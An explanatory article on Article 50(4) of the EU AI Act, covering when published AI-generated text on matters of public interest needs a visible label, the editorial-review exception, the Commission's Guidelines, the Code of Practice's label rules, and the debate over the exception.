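# Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act: disclosing AI-generated text on matters of public interest

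## What does Article 50(4) require, and where did the rule come from?

Article 50(4) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) is a transparency rule for people and organisations that publish AI-generated content in the course of their work. Under its second subparagraph, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to write or alter text, and who publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, has had to disclose since 2 August 2026 that AI generated or manipulated it. There are two exceptions. The first covers uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The second, which matters far more to publishers, applies where the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

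The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It regulates AI systems according to risk, banning a few practices and setting detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring. Article 50 addresses a milder problem, that people may not know they are dealing with AI. Besides text, it covers chatbots, machine-readable marking of AI output, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deep fakes.

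### Who must disclose, and what

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording in full, as amended in July 2026. The rule on text has two sentences, one stating the duty and one stating the exceptions.

The duty falls on deployers, which are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act distinguishes them from providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that sells a writing assistant is a provider, and a newspaper whose editors draft articles with it is a deployer. A publisher that builds and uses its own text generator is both, and has both sets of duties.

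According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines), using a system "under its authority" means being responsible for the decision to use it and for how it is used. Technical control is not required, so a newspaper is not exempt just because someone else runs the model. Journalists working under the newspaper's instructions do not become deployers themselves, and the newspaper remains the deployer when freelancers use the system on its behalf and under its control. A company that commissions an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. Neither is a hosting service, online platform or broadcaster that only passes on what others have made, although the Commission encourages such intermediaries to preserve any marking.

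Individuals can be deployers too. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this depends on whether they regularly gain an economic benefit from the activity or otherwise act in a business, trade or freelance capacity. By that test, a blogger who earns a steady income from a site on local politics falls under the Act, while a resident who posts an AI-written complaint about the town council for no gain does not.

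The rule also applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that their output will circulate in the EU, for instance because they direct or authorise its distribution there. It does not apply to them if their text reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control.

The deployer must tell readers only that the text "has been artificially generated or manipulated". Article 50(5) requires the deployer to do this clearly and no later than readers' first exposure to the text. The Act does not require disclosure of the AI system's name, the prompt or the share of the text that AI wrote. The word "manipulated" extends the duty to text that a human wrote and an AI system then altered. The duty also covers a broad range of subjects, from politics and public health to consumer safety and cultural developments that may be open to public debate.

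The exception for law enforcement is narrow and applies only if the law authorises the use. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review.

The editorial exception applies only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A carefully checked text for which nobody holds editorial responsibility still needs a label. So does an article that no one read before publication, even if the publisher has full legal responsibility for it. The European Commission's questions and answers are slightly unclear on this point. In the opening line of its answer, the Commission exempts any text that has had review or control, without mentioning editorial responsibility, which it defines later in the same answer.

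Meeting the test removes only this one disclosure duty. Article 50(6) preserves any other transparency obligations that EU or national law places on deployers.

### Machine-readable marks and deep fakes

Two neighbouring rules cover some of the same material. *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the Media and Journalism Research Center's plan for a study of how newsrooms apply the text rule, warns that people often confuse that rule with Article 50(2).

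Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and ensure that software can detect it as artificial, typically through a watermark or signed metadata. Readers will normally not see the mark. The duty applies regardless of the text's subject or whether anyone publishes it. Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the deployer's input, but Article 50(4) contains no matching exemption.

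Meeting one duty does not satisfy the other. A newspaper cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because the European Commission expects a disclosure that people can perceive without technical tools or any special action. An AI-written article that an editor has approved may lawfully appear without a visible label, but the approval does not affect the provider's obligation, so the text may still carry a watermark.

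The first subparagraph of Article 50(4) contains the deep fake rule, which binds deployers. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people, things, places or events, and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. Text alone therefore cannot be a deep fake. The rule has no public-interest condition, so a deep fake of a celebrity in a shampoo advertisement needs a label, although AI-generated advertising copy beside it usually does not. When a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, deployers must still disclose the deep fake, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

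The deepfake rule also has no editorial exception, which is the difference most likely to matter to a newsroom. Suppose a newspaper runs an AI-written article about a minister, illustrated with an AI-made photograph of the minister at a meeting that never took place. An editor checks and approves both, and the publisher holds editorial responsibility. The article needs no label, but the newspaper must still label the photograph. The lighter regime for creative works would not help, because the European Commission holds that when content is both informative and creative, its informative character prevails.

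The Act gives no reason for treating deep fakes and text so differently. One plausible reason is that a deep fake, by definition, falsely appears authentic, and an editor's approval does not change that. Text that an editor has checked and a publisher takes responsibility for is closer to an ordinary statement by that publisher, even if AI drafted it.

### How text entered the Act

The deep fake rule is older than the text rule. The Commission adopted its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council then redrafted it under the Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies (Council of the EU, *Fourth Presidency compromise text*, 2022). The original proposal put the disclosure duty in Article 52(3), which covered images, audio and video but did not mention text.

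The next year, in an opinion from the European Parliament (2022), the culture committee's rapporteur suggested that the list of high-risk technologies include those that news outlets use to create or disseminate machine-generated articles. This would have been much stricter than requiring a label, because the requirements for high-risk systems cover how a system is built, documented and supervised. The Act as adopted does not list such systems as high-risk.

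The Council agreed its general approach on 6 December 2022 and kept the disclosure duty limited to images, audio and video. The negotiating position Parliament endorsed on 14 June 2023 added the word "text" to the deep fake clause, but that clause concerned content depicting people as saying or doing things they had not said or done. Neither position contained a separate duty for text on matters of public interest, or an exception for text under editorial responsibility.

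The rule and its exception are both in the final Act. According to European Sources Online, the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May. The rule and exception therefore most likely date from the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission in the second half of 2023. The public record of those talks contains little about who asked for the exception or what they gave up for it.

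The only remaining official statement of reasons is *Recital 134*. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law, and courts use them to help interpret it. Nearly all of Recital 134 is about deep fakes and freedom of expression. Only the last sentence, which begins "In addition, it is also appropriate to envisage a similar disclosure obligation", covers text. It repeats the rule and the exception almost word for word, without explaining why the duty is limited to matters of public interest or why review and editorial responsibility should make a label unnecessary.

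The European Commission derives a purpose for Article 50 as a whole from recitals 132 to 136. It cites the risks of deception, misinformation and manipulation at scale, and wants people to be able to make informed decisions and media content to remain credible. This purpose is consistent with the editorial exception, but it would be equally consistent with a stricter or looser rule. The legislators' intentions are therefore very little help in settling borderline cases, which gives the later interpretive documents more practical influence than their legal rank suggests.

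### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

There is little dispute about how these documents rank. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's compliance guide, puts the Act first as the source of binding obligations, then the Guidelines as non-binding interpretation, then the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code). The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It expects to revise the Guidelines as experience and court rulings accumulate, and may withdraw them.

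In its Guidelines, the Commission asks publishers to make public the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. Article 50(4) contains no such requirement, and the Media and Journalism Research Center says the law does not appear to impose one. A publisher that withholds those details departs from the Commission's interpretation but does not in itself break the law by doing so, though an authority may well start from the Guidelines when it examines a case.

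The Code sets out practical measures that signatories can use to demonstrate compliance, with one section for providers and another for deployers. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI regulation, ran the drafting process and appointed independent experts, who wrote the Code in two working groups. The Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content* describes a seven-month process involving AI companies, associations of deployers, academics and civil society organisations. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have since assessed the Code as adequate. Had the Commission found it inadequate, Article 50(7) would have allowed it to impose common rules through an implementing act. Signing is optional, and Orrick notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

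The supporting documents came late relative to the date on which the duty began to apply:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 December 2025 | First draft of the Code |
| March 2026 | Second draft of the Code |
| 8 May 2026 | Draft Guidelines, open for comment until 3 June |
| 10 June 2026 | Final Code |
| 20 July 2026 | Commission approves the content of the Guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |
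| 2 December 2026 | Extra time under Article 50(2) ends for existing systems |

Deployers thus had less than eight weeks with the final Code, and thirteen days with the finished English text of the Guidelines, before the duty applied on 2 August. The Guidelines were not yet formally applicable on that date. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that translation into all the official languages would take time, and that the Guidelines would be formally adopted and become "applicable" only once every version was ready.

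That gap seems to have closed in the autumn. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the Guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission last updated the page on 5 November 2026, which fits reports of formal adoption on that day. But the page gives no separate adoption date and does not indicate whether the wording changed after July.

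The extra time in the last row of the table comes from the AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act that Parliament and Council approved in June 2026. It applies only to providers' duty to add machine-readable marking under Article 50(2). Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Deployers received no extension, so for four months a newspaper could have to label text from a tool whose provider did not yet have to mark its output.

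The European Commission's Guidelines exempt deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026. Text is exempt only if the deployer also published it before that date, so an AI-written article generated in July and published in September needs a label unless an exception applies. The Commission's questions and answers page is also looser here, and says only that content generated before 2 August needs no retroactive label. For a publisher with a backlog of AI-written drafts, the more detailed rule in the Guidelines is safer to follow.

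## Which texts need a label, and what must the label look like?

Unless an exception applies, a text needs a label if it meets four conditions: a deployer used AI to write or alter it, the deployer published it, it aims to inform the public, and it concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission explains these conditions in its Guidelines and gives four examples of texts that need a label and four of texts that do not.

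### The four conditions

Most publishers will know at once whether they are deployers. Adding a label does not change their status, so a broadcaster that labels someone else's AI content does not become a deployer.

It is less clear whether publishers outside the EU must label their texts. The Commission counts posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet as directing or authorising their distribution in the EU. It gives no matching example for text, but the same reasoning would cover a Canadian news site that publishes unreviewed AI-generated articles on an open website. That reading fits poorly with the exemption for channels a publisher can neither foresee nor control, which a small local site abroad could reasonably claim.

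The Commission takes its test for whether a text is published from EU court rulings on broadcasting and copyright. An indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated people must be able to read the text, at the same time or one after another. Text behind a paywall can still meet this test. Professional correspondence, posts on a company's internal network and messages in a small closed group do not count as published.

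A text's purpose is to inform if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so an AI-written opinion column qualifies just as a news report does. Short texts that communicate nothing of substance do not qualify.

Matters of public interest are those that are relevant to society at large, even if only locally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission lists politics, public administration, justice and law enforcement, fundamental rights, public security, public health, the environment and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate.

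The table applies these conditions to the Commission's examples. The Commission does not explain most of its answers, so the reasons are partly inference.

| Text | Label needed without editorial review? | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council decision | Yes | Local politics |
| AI-altered parts of a lifestyle-website article on how diets affect a disease in middle-aged women | Yes | Public health |
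| AI-altered report with investor information on a listed company's website | Yes | Economic and financial matters |
| AI-generated storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile | Yes | Public security |
| AI-generated fantasy novel | No | Does not aim to inform |
| AI-altered advertisement or product description | No, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | No matter of public interest |
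| Chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No | Not published |
| Consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with the law | No | Not published |

The kind of publisher matters little. The list includes lifestyle sites, publicly traded companies and weather services, and the newspaper must label the AI summary even though a human wrote the council article.

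Chatbot answers are probably the largest group of excluded texts. If someone asks a chatbot about the council's decision, the answer may be much the same as the newspaper's summary, but it needs no label under Article 50(4) because nobody else can see it. If the editor of a professional newsletter pastes that answer into the next issue, it is published and the duty applies.

In some cases, it is much less clear whether a text has been published. Suppose a housing association has an AI system write a newsletter item about next year's rent increase, and emails it to 4,000 tenants without anyone checking it. The association is a deployer, the item conveys facts, and social housing rents are a matter of local debate, but the item may not count as published because only tenants receive it. The Commission excludes text that only specific members of a closed, private group can read, which describes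 a tenant list fairly well. But its examples are small messaging groups and internal company networks, and 4,000 households with nothing in common except a landlord look more like a public. *SGAE* (2006), one of the rulings the Commission cites, supports that reading. The Court of Justice treated successive guests in the same hotel rooms as a public, and tenants also come and go.

The rent item therefore probably needs a label. Posting it on the association's open website would remove the doubt. An item in the same issue about the winner of the garden competition would need no label, because nothing about it seems to merit public debate.

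### Is "public interest" too broad?

Read literally, the Commission's list covers a large share of non-fiction. Under the general definition, the matter should merit debate, but the last category weakens this requirement by including anything that "may" be a subject of debate. The Commission adds that what counts as a matter of public interest can change over time and with context, so a publisher cannot settle the question once for a given topic.

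The rule is broad enough to affect businesses that would not think of themselves as informing the public. A description of a running shoe is outside the rule, but adding a paragraph about the shoe's recycled materials may bring it in. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, a guide for web designers, reports confusion about what counts as public interest and reads the rule as covering any AI-generated product claim that touches on the listed subjects. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, warns that labelling duties can cover too much and counts the public-interest threshold among the most difficult questions. Sekwenz worked from the second draft of the Code, and the Commission has since published its list, but much of the difficulty remains.

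In *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page introducing the Guidelines, the European Commission supports a wide rule by arguing that AI content is increasingly hard to distinguish from human work, and that people who know a text's origin can decide how far to rely on it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said when the Code came out that Europeans have a right to this knowledge "especially when such content can shape public debate", according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

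This is a good argument against limiting the rule to political news, since a careless article about diets can do at least as much harm as one about a council. It is a weaker argument for the open-ended final category. But the editorial exception removes much of the burden, because a publisher that reviews its texts and takes responsibility for them needs no label, however broad "public interest" is. The remaining burden falls mainly on organisations that publish AI text unreviewed, which are the rule's intended targets, and on small ones that cannot tell whether they are covered.

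### How much editing makes a text "manipulated"?

The text rule lacks the exemption for standard editing that providers have under Article 50(2). On a literal reading, a journalist who uses an AI spellchecker on a column about the budget has published manipulated text.

The Guidelines do not clearly settle what "manipulate" means in the text rule. The European Commission refers readers to section 4.2.1, which is about machine-readable marks and does not define the word. Section 4.1.1 explains that manipulation means an AI system alters existing content, and that Article 50(2) applies once the alteration goes beyond standard editing. Content that mixes AI and human work can also qualify.

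Section 4.3 describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, such as by correcting grammar and spelling, formatting, or making minor stylistic changes. Summarising is not standard editing, and neither is rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". The Commission is not quite consistent about style. Its general test is whether a material change affects the meaning, style *or* intent. If an AI system made a council press release chattier but kept every fact, that would be more than standard editing under the general test, but perhaps not under the rewriting example, which lists style together with structure and meaning.

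The same threshold probably applies to deployers. The Commission refers readers of the text rule to its chapter on Article 50(2) for the definition, and it would be strange if a spelling correction too trivial for a hidden watermark required a visible notice. Sekwenz also thinks that minor AI assistance may not make disclosure necessary, and suggests asking whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". But the legislators included an exemption for standard editing in Article 50(2) and not in Article 50(4), and a court could treat the omission as deliberate.

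The Commission lists AI-generated translations among the minor alterations that providers need not mark. Yet it also gives a human-reviewed AI translation of a human-written article as an example of the editorial exception. A publisher would need that exception only if the disclosure duty covered the translation. Practitioners disagree about translations. Orrick lists them as not exempt from the provider rule, which conflicts with the final Guidelines. Friedman treats them as small assistive edits that do not count as AI generation, though he finds the guidance "a little fuzzy". Orrick also notes that the Commission does not say which of its examples fall under the exemption for standard editing and which fall under the one for non-substantial alteration.

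In Friedman's summary, polishing a sentence a person wrote is fine, but generating one requires disclosure. This rule is useful for newsrooms but too strict for text outside the public-interest category. He describes the text rule as covering "fully AI-written text", which is too narrow because the Act also covers altered text.

Some indirect evidence suggests that trained people will also disagree about such cases. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examines how social media platforms label AI content. Its three researchers needed several rounds to write their coding rules, because EU guidance was often not concrete enough for the variety of posts. On the first 50 posts that all three coded, they agreed 74 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.51, which is poor, to 0.91.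 These numbers do not transfer directly to news articles, but the researchers were experienced and had a shared codebook, which most publishers will not have.

A publisher can safely treat summarising a text as manipulation and spellchecking as too minor to count. Labelling an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest is the cautious choice.

### Texts from before August 2026

Whether an older text is exempt depends on when it was published, whereas for a deep fake it depends on when it was generated. This is probably because the Act's rule for text applies to text "which is published".

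An AI-written article published in July 2026 stays exempt when new readers find it in December, even though the Commission otherwise treats each person's first exposure as a separate occasion for disclosure. The Guidelines do not cover revisions. If a publisher has AI rewrite part of that July article in October, the rewritten part is new manipulated text with a new publication date and should carry a label. The Commission encourages those who hold old, unlabelled deep fakes to label them anyway, within reason, but its request does not mention old texts.

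### What the label must look like

Article 50(5) requires a disclosure to be timely, clear and distinguishable, and to meet any accessibility rules that apply. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean that people notice and understand the disclosure, and "distinguishable" to mean that they can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. For text, the disclosure should appear at the start of the publication.

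A label in the terms of use does not meet the requirement, because readers can easily miss it under normal conditions and many never open the terms. The Commission also rejects notices that appear only in a manual or under layers of menus. But it allows the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to appear in the terms and conditions.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, gives more precise instructions, which bind only signatories. The main visual element of the label must be the capital letters "AI", both of the same height. Signatories may use the national-language acronym only if national language law rules out the English one. They can choose the size, colour and typeface as long as readers can see and recognise the label.

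The label goes above or at the top of the text, near the headline, or in a colophon (a short block of publication details) at the beginning. Readers should not have to click or hover to find it. Where appropriate, signatories may label only the part that AI wrote or altered, so a newspaper could label an AI summary but not the reporter's article beneath it.

The Code treats very short text more flexibly but does not exempt it. If a label would make single words or brief phrases hard to read, signatories may put a notice next to the output or tell readers at the start of a session that the service uses AI. Many such short texts will not inform the public and so need no label. The Code also does not require providers to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, because current techniques are not reliable at that length. When a short text does inform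 the public, as a brief emergency alert does, the visible notice may therefore be the only sign readers have that AI generated it.

Signatories must also consider readers with disabilities, children and older people. Labels need enough contrast, must not depend on colour vision and must work with screen readers. Article 50 relies on existing accessibility law rather than adding its own standard. The main laws are the directive on public-sector websites and the European Accessibility Act, which covers many consumer products and services.

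A label on text can be lost in copying, for example when another site reproduces an article's paragraphs but not the notice beside its headline. The Commission expects deployers with complicated distribution chains to take proportionate steps to prevent this, such as putting labelling conditions in contracts with partners. The Code only encourages signatories to work with platforms and other distributors to keep the label attached.

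### The EU icons and the abandoned categories

The Code comes with three free icons, labelled "AI generated", "AI modified" and, in the basic version, just "AI". PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* says "AI generated" is only for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting, while "AI modified" is for existing human work that AI has partly changed. An article that AI drafted and a reporter then expanded fits neither description well, so the basic icon is the natural choice.

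Using the icons is optional and does not prove compliance. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, offers Slovenian versions in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content* and confirms that deployers may use other clear labels. It also says that any label must meet the Code's rules on design and placement. This goes further than the Act for publishers that have not signed the Code, since the Act requires only that their labels satisfy Article 50(5).

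The AI Office tested several icon designs on users in a number of member states, measuring noticeability, understanding, trust and perceived authenticity. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people readily noticed all the designs, but versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports the Commission's broader claim that adding text improved performance on every measure. Neither account gives a sample size or the size of any difference. The Code states that the findings and methods will be published, but the full study does not seem to be out yet, so readers cannot judge how much the extra word helps.

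Even so, the Code does not require that word. The first draft, of December 2025, required signatories to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The second draft, of March 2026, included a possible common icon with more detailed information in a second layer, according to Sekwenz. In the final Code, signatories are only "encouraged" to state whether AI generated or modified the text, and what it changed. The distinction remains mainly in the choice of icons, and a signatory can avoid it by using the basic icon.

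One reason for this restraint is legal. Article 50(4) does not require deployers to say whether AI generated a text or only altered it, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a question-and-answer page about the Code, states that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. Dropping the categories also spares publishers from having to classify every mixed text. But readers lose information, because a two-letter label beside a headline can mean either that AI wrote the whole article or that it rewrote one paragraph. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argue that a generic "AI-generated" label can mislead people about how a text was produced, and that labels should show the degree of AI involvement.

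## When does human review remove the duty to label?

The editorial exception removes the duty to label AI-generated text if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for it. Many professional publishers will therefore never need these labels.

### What counts as review

A publisher can meet the first condition through either human review or editorial control. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example. Editorial control means that an editor or editorial body has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as doubtful facts or untrustworthy sources, and uses that power in practice.

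A newsroom's editors have not exercised editorial control over an article if none of them read it, even if they could have stopped its publication. The Commission also rejects spelling and grammar checks, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy as grounds for omitting the label. In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then checks only the grammar. Those articles need a label, however capable the second system is.

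This definition does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who used the AI system. A health journalist who has a model draft an article and then checks each claim against the medical studies can presumably count as the reviewer. The reviewer also doesn't have to change anything, so an accurate draft can be published as the model wrote it. The Commission sets no minimum time for a review, but a high volume of output can show that reviews are inadequate. An editor who approves 200 articles in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is rarely enough to check the facts.

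The same test applies outside journalism. A listed company can publish an AI-generated sustainability report without a label if professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed it. A civil protection agency can do the same with a safety warning that an official has approved. But a self-published AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. Selling the book through an online shop does not remove the duty to label it unless the shop reviews it.

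ZAW (2026), the German advertising federation, takes a more relaxed view in its guide to Article 50. It expects that the text rule will not cover advertising copy, and adds that published advertising will probably always have had the necessary review anyway. The second point is doubtful, because a client who approves an advertisement for its tone has not checked the facts. If the copy makes health claims, someone who can judge those claims needs to check them.

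Review also has to come after any substantive AI work. If someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after editorial sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated, and the exception no longer applies, presumably because the editor approved a different text. Suppose an editor approves a 900-word article on hospital closures, and the publishing software then uses AI to cut it to 300 words. The short version needs a label or a new review, even if a reporter wrote the original without AI. Because the Commission refers to "substantive" intervention, the exception should still apply after an automatic spelling correction.

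### Who holds editorial responsibility

The second condition is that a person or organisation has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The European Commission accepts an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. It asks publishers to make contact details public, and these can give a function, such as "editor-in-chief", instead of a person's name. A publisher whose legal notice already gives these details need not publish them again.

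The term "editorial responsibility" also appears in the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation that protects media services. There it means effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications for the purpose of providing a media service, whether or not the provider is liable under national law.

Editorial responsibility has a different meaning in the AI Act than in the Media Freedom Act. The Media Freedom Act's definition covers only media services, but under the AI Act a weather institute or a research centre can also hold editorial responsibility. The Media Freedom Act's definition also depends on control, regardless of liability, while the Commission reads the AI Act as requiring legal responsibility. The Commission calls the AI Act's term a distinct concept but wants authorities to interpret it in line with media law. The difference has little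 effect on a newspaper company that both controls its content and is legally responsible for it.

The choice between human review and editorial control can affect who is responsible for the text. According to *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, someone who exercises editorial control also assumes editorial and therefore legal responsibility. With human review, responsibility often remains internal, for example with a compliance department. A newspaper will therefore often meet both conditions through its normal editing, while a company that relies on its compliance staff should also settle who is responsible for the publication.

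### One article, four outcomes

Suppose a local news site has AI write an article about the council's plan to close a swimming pool. Whether the article needs a label depends on both conditions:

| Has a person reviewed the substance? | Does anyone hold editorial responsibility? | Example | Label needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | An editor checks the article against the council's papers, and the company that runs the site is legally responsible for it | No |
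| Yes | No | A retired council official checks the article for an anonymous site for which nobody has taken responsibility | Yes |
| No | Yes | The company's software publishes the article automatically, and the company is legally responsible for it | Yes |
| No | No | An anonymous site publishes the article automatically | Yes |

Reviewed articles for which nobody is responsible are probably rare, since an identifiable publisher is usually legally responsible for what it publishes. Established publishers are more likely to go wrong by automating publication and assuming that their legal responsibility is enough to remove the duty to label.

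### A gap between the Code and the Act

The Code describes the texts that need a label more narrowly than Article 50(4) does. Bontcheva and colleagues define "published text" as public-interest text that has had neither human review nor editorial control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, this covers only text that meets neither condition for the exemption. It would include the anonymous site's automated article about the swimming pool but leave out the company's, although Article 50(4) requires a label on both.

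The Act prevails over the Code, because a voluntary code cannot narrow a duty that binding law imposes. The Code quotes Article 50(4) in full, and the European Commission says the Code does not replace the Act.

The narrow definition is probably a logical error. The exception requires review *and* responsibility, so a text falls outside it if it lacks review *or* responsibility. The drafters kept "and" when they negated the conditions, and both earlier drafts contain the same mistake. It could still mislead signatories, particularly because the European Commission says that authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have followed the Code. Signatories should use the Act's test to decide which texts to label.

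### What publishers must be able to show

Commitment 4 of the Code explains how signatories can rely on the exception. Media service providers (professional media organisations or persons with editorial responsibility) may apply their existing review procedures and professional standards if they are already subject to editorial standards and to a system of regulation or self-regulation.

That last requirement could be hard for parts of the press to meet. EMMA and ENPA, which represent Europe's magazine and newspaper publishers, point out in comments on the Media Freedom Act that national regulators do not oversee press publications in most member states. Some countries have no press council, and some publications choose not to join one. A small independent newspaper in that position might have to follow the rules for other signatories.

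Those rules are fairly light. Bontcheva and colleagues ask all other signatories for a policy on review and editorial responsibility, proportionate to their size and resources. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the organisational measures and staff available for review. Signatories must also publish any contact details that are not already public. They do not have to document the review of each text.

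IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* summarises the Code as committing all signatories to have such a policy. The final wording does seem to include a company that labels all its AI text and never uses the exception. Both drafts were clearer because they limited the requirement to signatories that wanted to rely on the exception.

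The drafts also asked for different records:

| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Internal procedures and minimal documentation | Minimal documentation, including existing documents | Policies, which may rely on existing processes |
| Details of the responsible person or organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overview of measures and staff | Yes, including technical measures | Yes | Yes |
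| Date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
| Reference to the approved version | Yes | No | No |
| Media service providers | No separate rule | May rely on existing processes | May rely on existing procedures and standards |

The loss of the date and the reference to the approved version matters most, because an authority could have used them to compare the approved text with the published one and see whether AI changed it in between. Under the final Code, a signatory asked about a particular article may have only its general policy to show.

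In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists criticised the December proposal, calling the records an "unacceptable formalisation" of editorial work. The March draft dropped two of the items they had objected to, although other groups may have pressed for the same change.

Between May and July, the Commission made the test in its Guidelines stricter by requiring fact-checking in every human review, excluding automated review and adding the rule on AI changes after sign-off. It also made the exception easier to use by confirming that media service providers may rely on their existing editorial processes and by asking reviewers for relevant "knowledge" instead of "competence". Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the May draft, called the exception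 narrow and warned that a simple human "check" would not be enough, which remains true.

Publishers that have not signed the Code can also use the exception, but the European Commission expects them to show by other adequate means that they comply. It suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code, and says that authorities will probably need more detailed information from them. Commitment 4 is therefore likely to become the reference point even for publishers that have not signed the Code.

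### Is the exception justified?

*An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) criticises the exception by comparing it with the rule on hidden marks. Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models on 2 August. The watermark can appear in an email that Claude has only proofread, while a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a visible label if a named person signs it off. The Guidelines also require that person to examine the article's substance, but readers cannot tell from the article whether the review was careful.

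Even a reader who could detect the watermark could not learn from it whether anyone had checked the facts. Stan reports that the watermark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, and that by mid-August Anthropic had not released a tool for detecting it.

Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, argue that editorial review alone should not remove the label, because an AI-written article still comes from AI after an editor has fact-checked it. They think readers should be able to choose between human and AI authors just as they choose between journalists. They also observe that nearly everything a media organisation publishes is under some editorial control, so a broad exception would leave very little for the rule to cover. In their view, text should be exempt from the label only if a journalist has "sufficiently transformed" it, which takes more than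 paraphrasing.

This is a good argument about what the law should be, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 50(4). The exception applies where "the AI-generated content" has undergone review, which implies that the content can still be AI-generated afterwards. If a journalist had to transform the text until it no longer counted as AI-generated, the duty to disclose would not apply to it and the exception would be unnecessary. The Commission's test of substantive review fits the wording better.

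The Code nevertheless partly supports the critics. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, disclosure is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not whether the text is trustworthy. Checking a text can make it more trustworthy but cannot change its origin, so if origin is what matters, it is difficult to see why an editor's approval should remove the label.

The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists argue that press ethics and legally responsible editors already reduce the risk of harm from AI text, whatever tools journalists use. A reader harmed by a false article can hold the publisher to account, and an "AI" label would add little to that. *KI im Mediensektor (2026)*, a German commentary on AI in the media, notes that almost all the codes of German publishers, broadcasters and journalists commit them to keeping a human involved. These commitments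 are evidence of a professional norm, but they don't prove that someone reviewed a given article.

The exception may also encourage better journalism. If publishers see the label as a disadvantage, the exception gives them a reason to pay someone to check AI-written text. They would lose that reason if every AI-written article needed a label.

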